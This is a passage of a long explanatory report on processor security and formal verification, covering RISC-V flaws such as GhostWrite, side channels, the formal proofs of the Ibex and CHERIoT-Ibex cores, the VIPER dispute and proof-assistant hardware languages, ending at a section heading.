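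Even a proof covering every line of Earl Grey's RTL would have to assume that the random bits are unpredictable, because the chip derives secret keys from them. OpenTitan's published logic tests the bits for obvious faults, such as a generator stuck at zero, but it could not detect a generator whose output looks random to everyone except its designer.

lowRISC notes that Nuvoton's chips are not sold on the open market, so a researcher who wants to compare one with the source code has to remove it from a product such as a Chromebook. ICENI is also partly closed to outsiders. Design & Reuse's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Partner to Create First CHERIoT Commercial Tapeout* reports that SCI handles the non-public blocks and all dealings with the factory.

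### The price of opening everything

Sauter, Benz and colleagues (*Basilisk*, 2025) built the Basilisk chip without closed parts, using a 130 nm process from the German institute IHP, which publishes its design kit. The chip measures 34 square millimetres and has a CVA6 core, a memory controller, USB and a video output. It can run Linux, but it reaches only 62 MHz at the normal voltage, while Picobello's designers expect their chip to exceed 1,000 MHz.

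Most of that gap comes from the process, which dates from around 2001, and much less from the open tools. Along the way, Sauter and colleagues improved Yosys, the open program that turns RTL into a netlist, making the resulting circuit 2.3 times faster and shrinking its logic by a factor of 1.6. Gürkaynak thinks the open tools are closer to commercial ones than most people assume. He considers the lack of modern open kits a bigger obstacle and says a kit between 65 and 28 nm would be "a game changer". More than 300 people have signed an open letter asking for more such kits.

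Buyers can currently choose between a slow chip that is fully open and a fast one with closed parts. A speed of 62 MHz might be enough for a guarantee processor that only counts operations and checks signatures, but it would not be enough for one that also recomputes samples of an AI accelerator's work. Sauter and colleagues argue that opening every step lets anyone verify a chip without trusting its suppliers. However, a published design kit does not by itself show that the factory followed it.

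### GhostWrite

Supporters of open hardware often say that openness makes it more secure. The best test of that claim so far involves T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary that says it has sold more than four billion processors. T-Head published the source code of two cores, the C906 and the faster C910, as openC906 and openC910. Researchers treat the C910 as an open-source core. For instance, *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with CVA6.

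*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025), from the German information security research centre CISPA, describes a search for flaws in RISC-V chips that used no source code. The researchers connected eight commercial processor models from three companies to a server that sent them all the same short, random sequences of instructions. Since the processors follow the same ISA, they should produce the same results. The researchers investigated whenever one processor's results differed from the majority's. The method favours instructions that real programs rarely use, because the researchers expected manufacturers to have tested those least.

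It found the worst flaw, GhostWrite, in less than a second. Normally, the MMU checks each address a program uses and translates it into a physical one, the actual location in memory. The C910 and its relative, the C920, accept an instruction from a version of RISC-V's vector extension that they do not officially support. This instruction treats the program's address as a physical one and writes a byte there without checking it.

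Overwriting a single byte is enough to take over the machine. Thomas and colleagues changed the part of the Linux kernel that returns the user number for a running program, so that it always returned the administrator's number. An ordinary command then gave them full control without a password. They could also read any memory by changing page tables. This took between 32 and 94 seconds and worked in all 20 attempts.

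GhostWrite violates the assumption that the seL4 proof depends on. A kernel cannot use page tables to separate programs if an unprivileged instruction ignores the tables. The only software remedy is to disable the vector extension, which Linux has done on affected chips since version 6.14. In the researchers' tests, disabling it slowed memory copying on the C910 by up to 33%. CISPA told T-Head about the flaw in February 2024 and published it that August (Michely, 2024, *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*). By then, the cloud company Scaleway was renting out machines with the chip.

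Reading openC910 would not have revealed the flaw, because T-Head left the vector unit out of the published code. A developer explained that the vector extension was not yet official. Even a full proof that openC910 was correct would not have protected C910 owners from the flaw.

### A bug in published code

The C906's bug is in the published source, which makes it a more awkward case for supporters of openness. T-Head added an instruction that loads a value from memory and also updates the register holding the address. Using the same register for both purposes is "reserved" in the manual, meaning that programmers should not do it. Thomas and colleagues found that if a program does this and then executes two particular kinds of ordinary instruction, the processor stops until someone cuts the power. Any user can do this, even from inside a container meant to isolate their software. T-Head's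 extension cannot be switched off, so there is no remedy.

The researchers reproduced the hang in a simulation of openC906 with a six-instruction program. They also ran Cascade, the fastest tool for testing RISC-V source code, on both T-Head designs for 14 days on 64 processor cores. It found neither flaw, because neither design contains GhostWrite and Cascade does not generate the reserved form of the C906 instruction. Simulation is also slow. Cascade ran 26 instructions per second on openC910, while the CISPA method ran up to 59,205 per second on a real chip.

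A proof would have caught the C906 bug only if the specification required the processor to keep running after a reserved instruction, whatever else that instruction did. If the specification allows a reserved instruction to do anything, a processor that hangs satisfies it, and the proof succeeds. Every extension that a manufacturer adds needs an equally careful specification, and the official RISC-V specification does not cover those extensions.

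Two other processors, T-Head's C908 and SpacemiT's X60, also stop on certain invalid instructions. On one board with a SiFive core, the fault was in the firmware, which sometimes stored −1 instead of 0 at misaligned addresses. The board's maker has since fixed it.

### Leaks in chips that follow the rules

In *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, presented at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, Thomas and Gerlach combined these flaws with their work on side channels. They argued that RISC-V was young enough to avoid the mistakes of x86 and Arm, but that its manufacturers were repeating them.

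Some of the leaks come from features that work as intended. RISC-V processors count clock cycles and completed instructions, and ordinary programs could read both counters. If the cycle count rises much faster than the instruction count, the processor must be executing slow instructions. Thomas and Gerlach found that this happens when the processor handles an interrupt. Each key press causes an interrupt, so a spy program can record the timing of someone's typing and try to work out the text. Linux has since restricted access to the counters by default.

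Gerlach demonstrated a standard attack on the AES cipher on RISC-V chips. The attacker observes which parts of a lookup table enter the cache. The pattern was clearer on RISC-V than on x86 because the simpler processor produced less noise.

The out-of-order chips were also vulnerable to Spectre, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next, runs ahead on a wrong guess and leaves traces of secret data in the cache. In a recorded demonstration, an ordinary user read Linux's protected password file this way. x86 and Arm have a standard instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, but RISC-V had none at the time. Reading a timer had the same effect on the tested chips, but the ISA does not require this, so a future chip might behave differently. The two researchers had submitted patches for Linux, and an audience member said that proposals for the missing instruction were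 under discussion.

They also want manufacturers to make chips repairable. The RISC-V chips they studied had no equivalent of microcode updates. They recommend a switch to disable each feature and a way for the kernel to intercept a faulty instruction, even if these make the processor more complicated. But each mechanism would add to what must be verified, and an update that changes how instructions behave would require a new proof.

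Most of the processors tested have no public source code, so the findings are limited evidence about open RTL designs. They do show that an open ISA is not enough to make a processor secure. The ISA is a public document, and Arm publishes its own too, as a reader points out in a comment on the Eclipse Foundation's *How Secure Are RISC-V Chips?*. Spectre and the Pentium bug were flaws in the processors themselves.

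### What outsiders can do with the source

The same article summarizes the disagreement over openness well. Rupert Baines of the processor company Codasip recalls that a Princeton team found several errors in the RISC-V specification in 2017, which the community then fixed. Peter Laackmann of the chip maker Infineon replies, in effect, that someone has to actually check an open design. He mentions open software that everyone assumed somebody had checked, until it failed after 20 years. Nicole Fern of the security company Riscure adds that anyone can publish a design with a hidden weakness or try to add one to a shared project. Another reader objects that finding a hardware bug matters less than being able to fix it.

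The C906 bug supports Laackmann's view. The processor's source was public, but the people who found the bug did so by testing a chip. The source then let them confirm that the error was in the design and not from manufacturing. They could not do this for the C908 or the X60. Thomas and Gerlach ended their talk by asking companies to publish more designs.

Open-source designs also let researchers test a core's internal state, whereas on a closed chip they can only measure what leaks out. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing* (2025), a study of Rocket and BOOM, in effect runs two copies of a core with different secrets and looks for differences in their internal state. This is a practical counterpart of noninterference. By steering its random programs towards those that make the copies diverge further, the tool found vulnerabilities in BOOM sooner than unguided testing did.

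Open designs also help physical testing. The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC has attacked Earl Grey chips in its laboratory, and its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes an effort to find weaknesses in the chip and ways to harden it. Fraunhofer worked with Google and lowRISC, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may make fixes more likely to reach everyone. Since 11 September 2026, it has required companies to report actively exploited flaws. It also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it develops, a rule lowRISC expects to benefit from. If a company builds Ibex into a product and corrects an error, the correction should return to the public design, although chips already sold would keep the error.

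The strongest reason to publish a processor's source is that people need to read a design to prove theorems about it. CISPA could test closed chips without the source, by running millions of instructions on them. Outsiders can now repeat the proof for the Ibex core. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* reports that the proof used to require a commercial model checker but now runs on free tools in under 45 minutes.

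## Proving a commercial core as it stands

lowRISC and a group at Oxford led by Tom Melham think that proof effort should go to cores that companies already build into products. Such a core has users, software and engineers who fix its bugs, so a proof about it is useful as soon as it exists. In IoT Insider, Peter Sewell of Cambridge comments that the proof for CHERIoT-Ibex shows full formal verification to be viable "with reasonable effort".

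The proof took little effort compared with seL4's 11 person-years. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* traces the work to an undergraduate project by Ray Lin, which Louis-Emile Ploix, another undergraduate, continued. Ploix's timeline lists three summers of work. In 2023 he proved that CHERIoT-Ibex executes each instruction correctly, in 2024 he extended the proof to ordinary Ibex and to whole runs of the processor, and in 2025 he made it work without commercial software. The comparison with seL4 is a little unfair, since Ploix had colleagues and other people had already written the ISA specification.

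In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report that they began finding bugs very soon after connecting the specification to the core. Arm had already used a similar method on eight of its own processors. Its proofs, like the riscv-formal checks, covered only a fixed number of clock cycles, whereas the Ibex proofs have no such limit.

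### The specification as a circuit

The formal specification of RISC-V is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction set architectures. RISC-V International, which maintains RISC-V, chose the Sail model as an official reference in 2020. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) notes that Sail can generate definitions for the proof assistants Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq, so a kernel proof and a processor proof could in principle share one specification.

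A Sail entry is short. In *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*, Ploix reproduces the entry for adding a constant to a register. It widens the constant to register width, adds it to the value in the source register and puts the sum in the destination register.

Model checkers accept hardware languages such as SystemVerilog, in which Ibex is written, but not Sail, so a Sail specification has to be translated first. In an earlier Oxford project on a core called CHERI-Flute, researchers translated the specification by hand. This took so much work that they covered only instructions that succeed and left out the more than a dozen ways an instruction can fail. For Ibex, the team used a new compiler that turns Sail into SystemVerilog.

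The compiled specification is a circuit with no storage of its own. Its inputs are the contents of the registers that the ISA defines, the bits of one instruction, any pending interrupt, and the data memory will return. Its outputs are the new register contents and the requests the instruction should send to memory.

Ploix and colleagues had to edit the specification first because the Sail model is stricter than the English manual in a few places. For example, after a breakpoint instruction, the manual allows a processor to record either zero or the current address, while Sail allows only the address. The researchers are confident that their edited version still complies with RISC-V, but they acknowledge that the proof applies only to that version.

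### Comparing the core with the specification

The specification circuit completes each instruction in one step, whereas Ibex spreads the work over a pipeline. One instruction may be writing its result while the next is executing, and a slow memory response can stall both.

The model checker works on the core and the specification circuit side by side. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the specification circuit reads the core's registers and computes what the instruction should do. A set of extra registers, called the pipeline follower, carries this answer along with the instruction and pauses whenever the core pauses. Each time the core changes a register or sends a request to memory, the model checker compares it with the stored answer.

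These comparisons show only that an instruction works if the registers were right when it started, so they would miss a bug that corrupted a register between two instructions. The proof therefore also requires continuity, meaning that the register contents at the start of each instruction must equal the specification's output for the previous one. Further properties require the core to send the right number of memory requests in the right order. A liveness proof shows that another comparison always follows. Without it, the comparisons would miss a core that froze, as T-Head's C906 does, because a frozen core never reaches the next comparison.

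Ploix, in *Design and Large Scale Formal Verification of Modern Embedded Microprocessors*, fits the argument that joins these pieces onto one slide. Let sₙ be the core's state at comparison n, and let abs(sₙ) be the part of that state that the ISA defines. Let iₙ be the inputs and Spec the specification circuit. The model checker proves that

Spec(abs(sₙ), iₙ) = abs(sₙ₊₁).

Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the states that the specification passes through when it runs alone. If abs(s₀) = a₀, the equation gives abs(s₁) = a₁, and repeating the step gives abs(sₙ) = aₙ for every n. The 2025 paper assumed that abs(s₀) = a₀, meaning that the core and the specification start in the same state. Ploix later used Lean to check that the model checker's properties together imply that the core and the specification produce the same outputs.

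### Induction over clock cycles

A model checker cannot simulate a processor forever, so it proves most of these properties by induction. Rosemeyer (2025) explains the method in *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. In its simplest form, 1-induction, the tool checks that a property holds at the start and that if it holds in one clock cycle, it also holds in the next. The second check covers every value the registers could contain, including those they never reach in practice.

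1-induction can fail to prove a true property. For example, suppose a register holds a number from 0 to 7 and starts at 0. It goes up by one every cycle, except that 2 and 7 are both followed by 0, so it repeats 0, 1, 2 and never holds 4. 1-induction cannot prove that it never holds 4, because if the register held 3, the property would be true in that cycle and false in the next. This counterexample is spurious because the register never reaches 3, but the check does not exclude it.

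With 2-induction, the tool assumes that the property has held for two cycles in a row. To reach 4 next, the register would have to hold 3 now and a value that leads to 3 in the cycle before. No value leads to 3, because 2 is followed by 0, so the proof succeeds once the tool has also checked the first two cycles. Proving that the register never holds 7 takes 5-induction, because the unreachable values 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a four-cycle sequence that leads to 7.

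Looking back over more cycles does not always help. If a stall signal can freeze the register, the register could stay at 3 for any number of cycles before moving to 4, so plain k-induction fails for every k. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) describes the same problem in a larger core, where a wrong result could wait in the pipeline indefinitely before the core used it.

Proving a lemma first solves this. "The register never holds 3" passes 1-induction even with the stall signal, because no other value leads to 3. Once the tool can assume this lemma, "the register never holds 4" also passes 1-induction.

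### Nine hundred properties in order

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving one property and then assuming it in the proof of the next. The order matters, because two false properties could each pass if each assumed the other. The Ibex proof has about 900 properties, and each step may assume everything proved in the steps before it. lowRISC reports that with these assumptions most of the properties pass by 1-induction or 2-induction, which keeps the whole run under 45 minutes.

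People found almost all of the lemmas by hand. An engineer runs the tool, gets a spurious counterexample, works out why the core can never reach the state it shows, and writes the reason down as a new lemma. Ploix and colleagues expect few of these lemmas to be directly usable on another core, because the lemmas depend on Ibex's microarchitecture.

In the open toolchain, Slang reads the SystemVerilog, Yosys turns it into a netlist, and the model checker rIC3 searches for a proof or a counterexample. lowRISC had to extend the link between Slang and Yosys, which did not support the language engineers use to write properties. Yosys is slow on a specification this large, so it produces a single file with all the properties. Another program then divides them into groups and runs many copies of rIC3 at once.

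lowRISC now runs the proof as part of Ibex's automatic checks, so a change to the design that breaks a property should show up quickly. Its engineers still recommend Jasper, Cadence's commercial tool, for working out what a counterexample means.

### What the theorem covers

The result, according to Ploix, is that given the same inputs, Ibex and the Sail specification "will produce the same sequence of memory operations in the same order forever". Comparing memory operations makes sense because a core affects the rest of the chip mainly through them.

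lowRISC describes the caveats as relatively minor and names instruction fetch, unspecified behaviour and the configuration of the core. The 2025 paper, which verified Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex in nearly the same configuration, gives the details:

| Part of the core | Treatment in the 2025 proofs |
|---|---|
| Instruction fetch | separate proof that an instruction leaves the fetch buffer with the address it had on entry |
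| Multiplication and division | no complete proof |
| Bit-manipulation instructions | switched off |
| Debug mode and memory bus errors | assumed never to occur |
| Debug registers and performance counters | no check, largely for lack of a full specification |
| Memory delays | assumed to last at most 10 cycles |

The missing arithmetic is a serious gap, because the proof would not cover an error like the one in the Pentium's divider. OX-FV, a temporary laboratory that Melham's group ran from May to August 2026, included multiplication and division for CHERIoT-Ibex among its research topics. The bit-manipulation instructions matter too, since another group found a bug in some of them. Ibex has many build options, so whether the theorem applies to the Ibex in a particular product depends on the options the product's designers chose. The theorem also covers only the core, not the rest of the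 chip.

Ordinary Ibex was production-ready and had been tested extensively, but the proof work still found an error in its memory protection. Instead of an MMU, Ibex has a few registers that list the regions of memory software may use. If a program changed these registers with one particular instruction, the core checked the next instruction against the old list. Ploix and colleagues do not consider this a significant vulnerability.

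### Capabilities in hardware

CHERI, a research architecture in development since 2010, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. These resemble seL4's capabilities, but the processor enforces them and each one refers to a range of memory. A capability contains an address, lower and upper bounds, a set of permissions and a one-bit tag that marks it as valid. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, so a program can't forge one by writing the right bits.

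Capability security depends on monotonicity, a rule that forbids any instruction from widening a capability's bounds or adding to its permissions. A program that could widen one capability might eventually reach all of memory.

CHERIoT-Ibex has to fit all this into 64 bits plus the tag, so it stores only part of each bound and works out the rest from the address. Suppose, in decimal, that a capability stores only the last two digits of its bounds, 20 and 60. With the address 4735, the bounds are 4720 and 4760. If the address changes to 9935, the same digits give 9920 and 9960, a region the program had no right to use. The hardware must therefore check address changes and clear the tag if the bounds would move.

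### The bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex

Ploix and colleagues found around 30 bugs in the core, almost all in the CHERI extensions, and counted four that broke monotonicity. One of these involved an instruction that loads a capability from memory. When a certain bit made the instruction illegal, the core raised an exception but still sent the memory request. If the reply arrived just as another instruction was finishing, the core merged the two addresses and stored the result without the necessary check, so the bounds could move.

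Another bug was an overflow in the bounds check for loads and stores. The core compared the address with the upper bound minus the size of the access. For a four-byte access with an upper bound of 0, the subtraction wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, so almost every address passed.

A third flaw depended on an interrupt. If a program jumped outside its permitted code, the core detected this only when memory responded. If an interrupt arrived during that wait, the core saved a capability with the illegal address, again without checking whether the bounds had moved. The designers had thought the check unnecessary because they expected instruction fetch to have already handled the problem.

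The researchers caught the first and third of these with a lemma that every capability in the core is well formed. They proved it block by block, showing that a block that holds and receives only well-formed capabilities will also store and send only well-formed ones. The design was still fairly immature, and they concede that ordinary testing would have found some of the 30 bugs. They doubt it would have found many of the subtler ones, which appear only when several instructions interact.

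The final theorem for CHERIoT-Ibex allows one deliberate difference between the core and its specification. The core sometimes clears a tag that the specification would keep, so the proof compares it with a slightly stricter specification. This is safe because clearing a tag only removes rights. According to Ploix, the announcement of CHERIoT-Ibex's CHERI certification in March 2026 cited the formal work as central.

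### From the ISA to the core

Like the seL4 team, CHERI's designers proved security theorems about the specification itself, in their case the ISA. Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues published the proofs for CHERI-MIPS, an early version of CHERI, in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (2020). They first defined the capabilities a program can reach. These include the valid capabilities in its registers, any it can load using those, and any weaker versions it can make from them. The program can also seal a capability, which locks it against use, or unseal one if it holds the right authority.

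They then proved in Isabelle that this set cannot grow before control passes to other code, whatever instructions the program runs. The theorem holds only if the program cannot obtain permission to access the system registers. A further theorem shows that a correctly isolated program cannot change memory outside its own region. The proofs run to 33,000 lines, about half of them generated by scripts, and took around three person-years.

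The work uncovered mistakes in the formal specification. For example, older MIPS store instructions could write one byte past the permitted region. A core that correctly implemented that version of the specification would have had the same flaw.

Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues did the same kind of work for Morello, a CHERI prototype from Arm with a far larger ISA, in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2022). *Morello-Cerise* (2025) adds a proof about how Morello protects software components from unknown code.

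A security theorem proved about the specification also holds for a core that correctly implements it, much as seL4's security theorems hold for its C code. The core and the specification produce the same sequence of memory operations, so the core can't make a write that the theorem rules out for the specification.

lowRISC concludes that any security property of RISC-V is therefore "implicitly proved of Ibex". This is right for properties of what the core reads and writes, within the caveats above. It does not extend to timing, which the ISA leaves out. Nienhuis and colleagues add that an ISA deliberately leaves some choices to the hardware designer, and a malicious design could leak information through those choices while still obeying the ISA.

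The two kinds of proof must also cover the same ISA, but the theorems above are about CHERI-MIPS and Morello, while the verified core implements CHERIoT. A complete proof would need a matching theorem about the CHERIoT specification that the core proof uses.

### Running real machine code on the verified design

Rosemeyer's thesis takes a more direct route from hardware to software. The CHERIoT operating system contains a short routine, the unsealer, that unlocks sealed capabilities for its memory allocator. Rosemeyer modelled the routine's machine code in Jasper as a sequence of instructions passing through the RTL design of CHERIoT-Ibex. The property to be proved was that the routine leaks no sensitive capability or anything derived from one.

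The thesis reports a complete verification of the unsealer and a previously unknown bug that leaked the pointer to the unlocked object during exception handling. Its results for the switcher, the more privileged code that switches the processor between threads, are only partial and involve simplifications. Proof time grew roughly in proportion to program length.

This approach doesn't depend on a correct compiler or a separate model of the ISA, because the proof is about the actual instructions running on the RTL design. But the result applies to only one core, whereas a proof about software on an ISA model, like seL4's, applies to every core that follows the ISA. The unsealer is also tiny compared with seL4, so the thesis is better evidence that such proofs are possible than that they will scale to a kernel.

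### Whether to trust the tools

A model checker is a complicated search program without the small trusted core of a proof assistant such as Isabelle, so a bug in the checker could produce a false verdict of "proved".

rIC3 can answer much of this objection by producing a certificate with each proof. For the counter described earlier, a suitable certificate would be the statement "the register never holds more than 2". A separate program only has to confirm that this is true at the start, that it stays true from one cycle to the next and that it rules out 4. Finding such a statement may take a long search, but checking it is easy. Anyone who checks the certificates no longer has to trust rIC3. Running the same properties on Jasper gives a second opinion.

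The certificates cover only the circuit that rIC3 receives. The Sail compiler, Slang and Yosys therefore remain in the trusted base, since a translation error in any of them could lead rIC3 to produce a valid certificate for the wrong circuit. Ploix and colleagues ran Sail's existing tests on the compiled specification and found few translation errors, though they say that further validation would help. The trusted base also includes the handwritten code that matches the core's memory signals, which arrive over many cycles, with the specification's single step. People have to check this code by reading it.

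### Moving to a core that runs Linux

lowRISC and the Oxford group are now applying the method to CVA6-CHERI, a version of the 64-bit CVA6 core. Ploix and van der Maas reported in March 2026 that they had proved the register results of CHERI's register instructions, basic arithmetic and, except when they cause exceptions, jumps. They had still to cover memory, exceptions, control registers and the program counter. The work had found five bugs, including one that could give a capability the wrong bounds.

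CVA6, the larger core, needs a different proof strategy. It keeps a list of unfinished instructions whose results may wait several cycles, and the specification circuit is too big to check those results directly. The researchers instead copy the core's execution units and prove that each waiting result matches the copy's.

Ordinary CVA6 also has many bugs to fix before anyone could prove it correct. *VSpector* (2026) reports 73 distinct bugs in CVA6 and XiangShan, 42 of them new, found by automatically comparing the two cores with the RISC-V manuals. Developers had fixed 19 and confirmed another 11 by publication.

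The CVA6-CHERI proof is part of COSMIC, a UK government-backed project to build an open 64-bit secure enclave, a part of a chip isolated to protect sensitive data. lowRISC (2025) expects the project to run until March 2028.

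## Building a processor inside a proof assistant

The Ibex proof started from a finished core, which left several translation tools in its trusted base. Adam Chlipala's group at MIT and several other groups prefer to write the processor from the start in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, inside a proof assistant such as Rocq. The processor, the compiler and the software are then all defined in the same logic, so their proofs can be combined into one theorem.

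Joining the compiler and processor proofs also removes the ISA specification from the trusted base. Suppose the specification swapped "add" and "subtract". A compiler proved against it would emit "subtract" whenever a program adds two numbers, and a processor proved against it would add whenever it received "subtract". The program would still print the right sum. The mistake would do harm only if the two proofs used different versions of the specification, or if someone ran other software on the processor.

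### FM8501, FM9001 and VIPER

*FM8501* (Hunt, 1985) described the first microprocessor with a proof that reached down to its logic gates, a 16-bit design with eight registers. Its 32-bit successor, the FM8502, became the base of the "CLI stack", named after the Texas company Computational Logic, Inc., which put verified compilers and applications on top of the verified processor. The next version, the FM9001, was fabricated. *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* (Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann, 1994) shows that the chip's netlist matches the processor as a machine-code programmer sees it. This proof goes one layer lower than the Ibex proof, which stops at the RTL design.

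In a similar project, a team of three at the British Ministry of Defence's research establishment in Malvern designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a processor for systems whose failure could kill people. It had no interrupts and stopped whenever it detected an error. Charter Technologies, a small company, bought licences to sell tools for it. In 1988 the company's managing director, Digby Dyke, advertised VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

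NASA asked Computational Logic to examine the claim. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that most of the proof was missing. The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the gates, and a complete proof needed to connect all four.

John Cullyer, who led the team, had connected the top two levels with a proof on paper. Avra Cohn at Cambridge then redid it in the proof assistant HOL, which took six months and more than a million inference steps. Cohn found errors in the second level that Cullyer had missed. For example, its check for illegal instructions used the previous instruction instead of the current one. The chips didn't have these errors, because the designers had written that level only for the proof.

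Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the third, a diagram of the processor's main blocks. She stopped in 1988 with the proof unfinished, partly because nobody had built a library of theorems about strings of bits.

For the lowest level, the designers used simulation to compare the gates with the block diagram. They could mark an input as "unknown", so one simulation covered several cases, and they ran more than 6,000 patterns. The simulations exposed errors in early versions of the design, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case. The designers checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate 4-bit slices. The simulator used a different language from the proofs, so someone had to translate the block diagram by hand.

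Brock and Hunt also criticised the specification because it defined addition as an operation on strings of bits, with no theorem linking this operation to the addition of signed integers. Even with a perfect proof of the processor, a programmer could not have proved that a VIPER program correctly adds two numbers.

They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Their company was developing its own formally verified processor, so they had a stake in the conclusion. But Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft, and Cohn had already published similar doubts.

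Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, that nobody had found an error in the design, and that the ministry was not using the processor in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991).

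A proof assistant would settle much of this dispute today because it rejects proofs with missing steps, but it cannot check an advertisement. "Formally verified Ibex" fairly describes lowRISC's result, though a buyer could easily assume the proof covers multiplication and division, which it does not.

Brock and Hunt drew two lessons that people who build processors inside proof assistants still follow. The first is to use a single logic from top to bottom. The FM8502's proofs did this, so nobody had to translate between languages by hand. The second is that people who know the design should take part in the proof. Hunt was an experienced hardware designer, while Cohn had to verify an unfamiliar design after others had finished it. The Ibex proof weakens the second lesson, since undergraduates did much of the proof for a core that other people had designed, though they had far better automatic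 tools than Cohn did.

### Checking a pipeline by emptying it

A simple processor that finishes each instruction before starting the next is fairly easy to compare with its ISA, because its registers match the ISA's after every instruction. In a pipelined processor they may never all match, since some instructions are always half done. In 1994 Jerry Burch and David Dill of Stanford published a solution called the flushing method. It finds the ISA state that a pipeline corresponds to by stopping the flow of new instructions, letting the pipeline finish those it has already started, and then reading the registers.

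Take a pipeline with two stages. The first stage fetches an instruction, reads the registers and computes the result. The second stage writes the result to a register one cycle later. The program has three instructions:

1. a = a + 1
2. b = a + a
3. c = b + 1

The registers a, b and c start at 1, 0 and 0.

| Clock cycles completed | Registers a, b, c | Result waiting to be written | Registers after flushing | ISA after the same number of instructions |
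|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | none | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | a = 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | b = 4 | 2, 4, 0 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 0 | c = 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 |

The registers lag one instruction behind the ISA, but the flushed registers always match the ISA. During the second cycle, instruction 2 needs the new value of a while the second stage is still writing it. The pipeline therefore has to take the value 2 directly from the waiting result, which engineers call forwarding.

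Running one program proves little. Burch and Dill's method instead checks one equation for every possible state q of the pipeline:

flush(step(q)) = ISA(flush(q)).

The left side runs the pipeline for one ordinary cycle and then empties it, while the right side empties it first and then executes one instruction according to the ISA. If the two sides agree for every q, induction extends the result to programs of any length.

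Suppose the designer forgot to include forwarding, and let q be the state after one cycle. On the left, instruction 2 reads the old value, 1, and computes b = 2, so the registers end up as 2, 2, 0. On the right, emptying the pipeline gives 2, 0, 0, and the ISA then computes b = 4, so the two sides differ and the check exposes the bug.

Burch and Dill made the check automatic by having their tool treat arithmetic operations, such as addition, as unknown functions that always give the same output for the same inputs. This is enough to find mistakes in forwarding, because the pipeline and the ISA use the same functions. The check would miss a mistake inside the adder or, in a larger processor, a wrong entry in the divider's table.

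Real pipelines also stall, so the equation must allow the ISA state to stay unchanged in a cycle when no new instruction starts. A pipeline that stalls forever would then satisfy the equation, so a separate proof of progress is necessary, as it was for Ibex. A more serious limitation is that the equation involves the whole core at once. The formula grows with the time the pipeline takes to empty, and out-of-order execution makes it larger still.

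### Rules and replaceable modules

Kami, Kôika and Fjfj are languages inside Rocq that break such a proof into small pieces. According to *NoC-Out* (2026), all three derive from Bluespec, an industrial hardware language in which the designer describes a circuit as a set of rules. A rule has a condition and an action. A slightly different version of the two-stage pipeline, which waits for results instead of forwarding them, needs two rules:

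- **Execute:** if the queue of waiting results has room, and holds no result for a register that the next instruction reads, compute that instruction and add its result to the queue.
- **Write:** if the queue is not empty, move the oldest result into its register.

Both rules can fire in the same clock cycle, which makes the circuit a pipeline. But the language guarantees the same outcome as if the rules had fired one after the other, so a proof can deal with each rule separately. For a design with ten rules, the proof has ten cases instead of up to 1,023 combinations.

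The proof for this pipeline must show that the registers, once updated with every waiting result, match the ISA's registers. The write rule moves a waiting result into the registers, so applying all the waiting results still gives the same values, and the ISA takes no step. The execute rule adds the result of one instruction, so the ISA takes one step. This is the same idea as flushing, but without simulating the pipeline as it empties.

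Modules keep the proofs small as a design grows. A module hides its registers from the rest of the chip and offers methods, such as "add" and "remove" for the queue. In hardware, the queue might be a ring of eight registers with one pointer to the oldest entry and another to the next free place. The queue's specification is a list. The designer proves once that the ring refines the list, and can then use the list instead of the ring in every later proof about the pipeline. If someone replaces the ring with a faster circuit, they only have to prove that the new circuit refines the same list.

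Two facts make this work, and Lee and Kang (2026) state both in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, which uses Fjfj for a much larger design. First, if A refines B and B refines C, then A refines C, so a proof can go through as many intermediate designs as is convenient. Second, if a module refines its specification, any design that contains the module refines the same design with the specification in its place. Their theorem holds for any number of cores and any buffer size, whereas a model checker normally needs these numbers fixed in advance.

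The three languages make different compromises. Kami has modules, but *heRVé* notes that nobody actively maintains it any more. In Kôika, which came from some of the same people, the designer fixes the order in which rules take effect, so a proof can also cover what happens in each clock cycle. If a compiler can choose which rules fire when, a proof about the rules shows what the processor computes but not how long it takes. Kôika also has a verified compiler, as did Fe-Si, an earlier language that Braibant and Chlipala (2013) presented in *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis*. Kôika lacks modules, but *NoC-Out* proposes a way to reason about its designs piece by piece. Fjfj keeps modules but restricts how a single rule may write to the same register, which leaves fewer cases to rule out. *Granite* (2026) uses modular proofs in Rocq for leakage contracts.

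### Silver and the CakeML compiler

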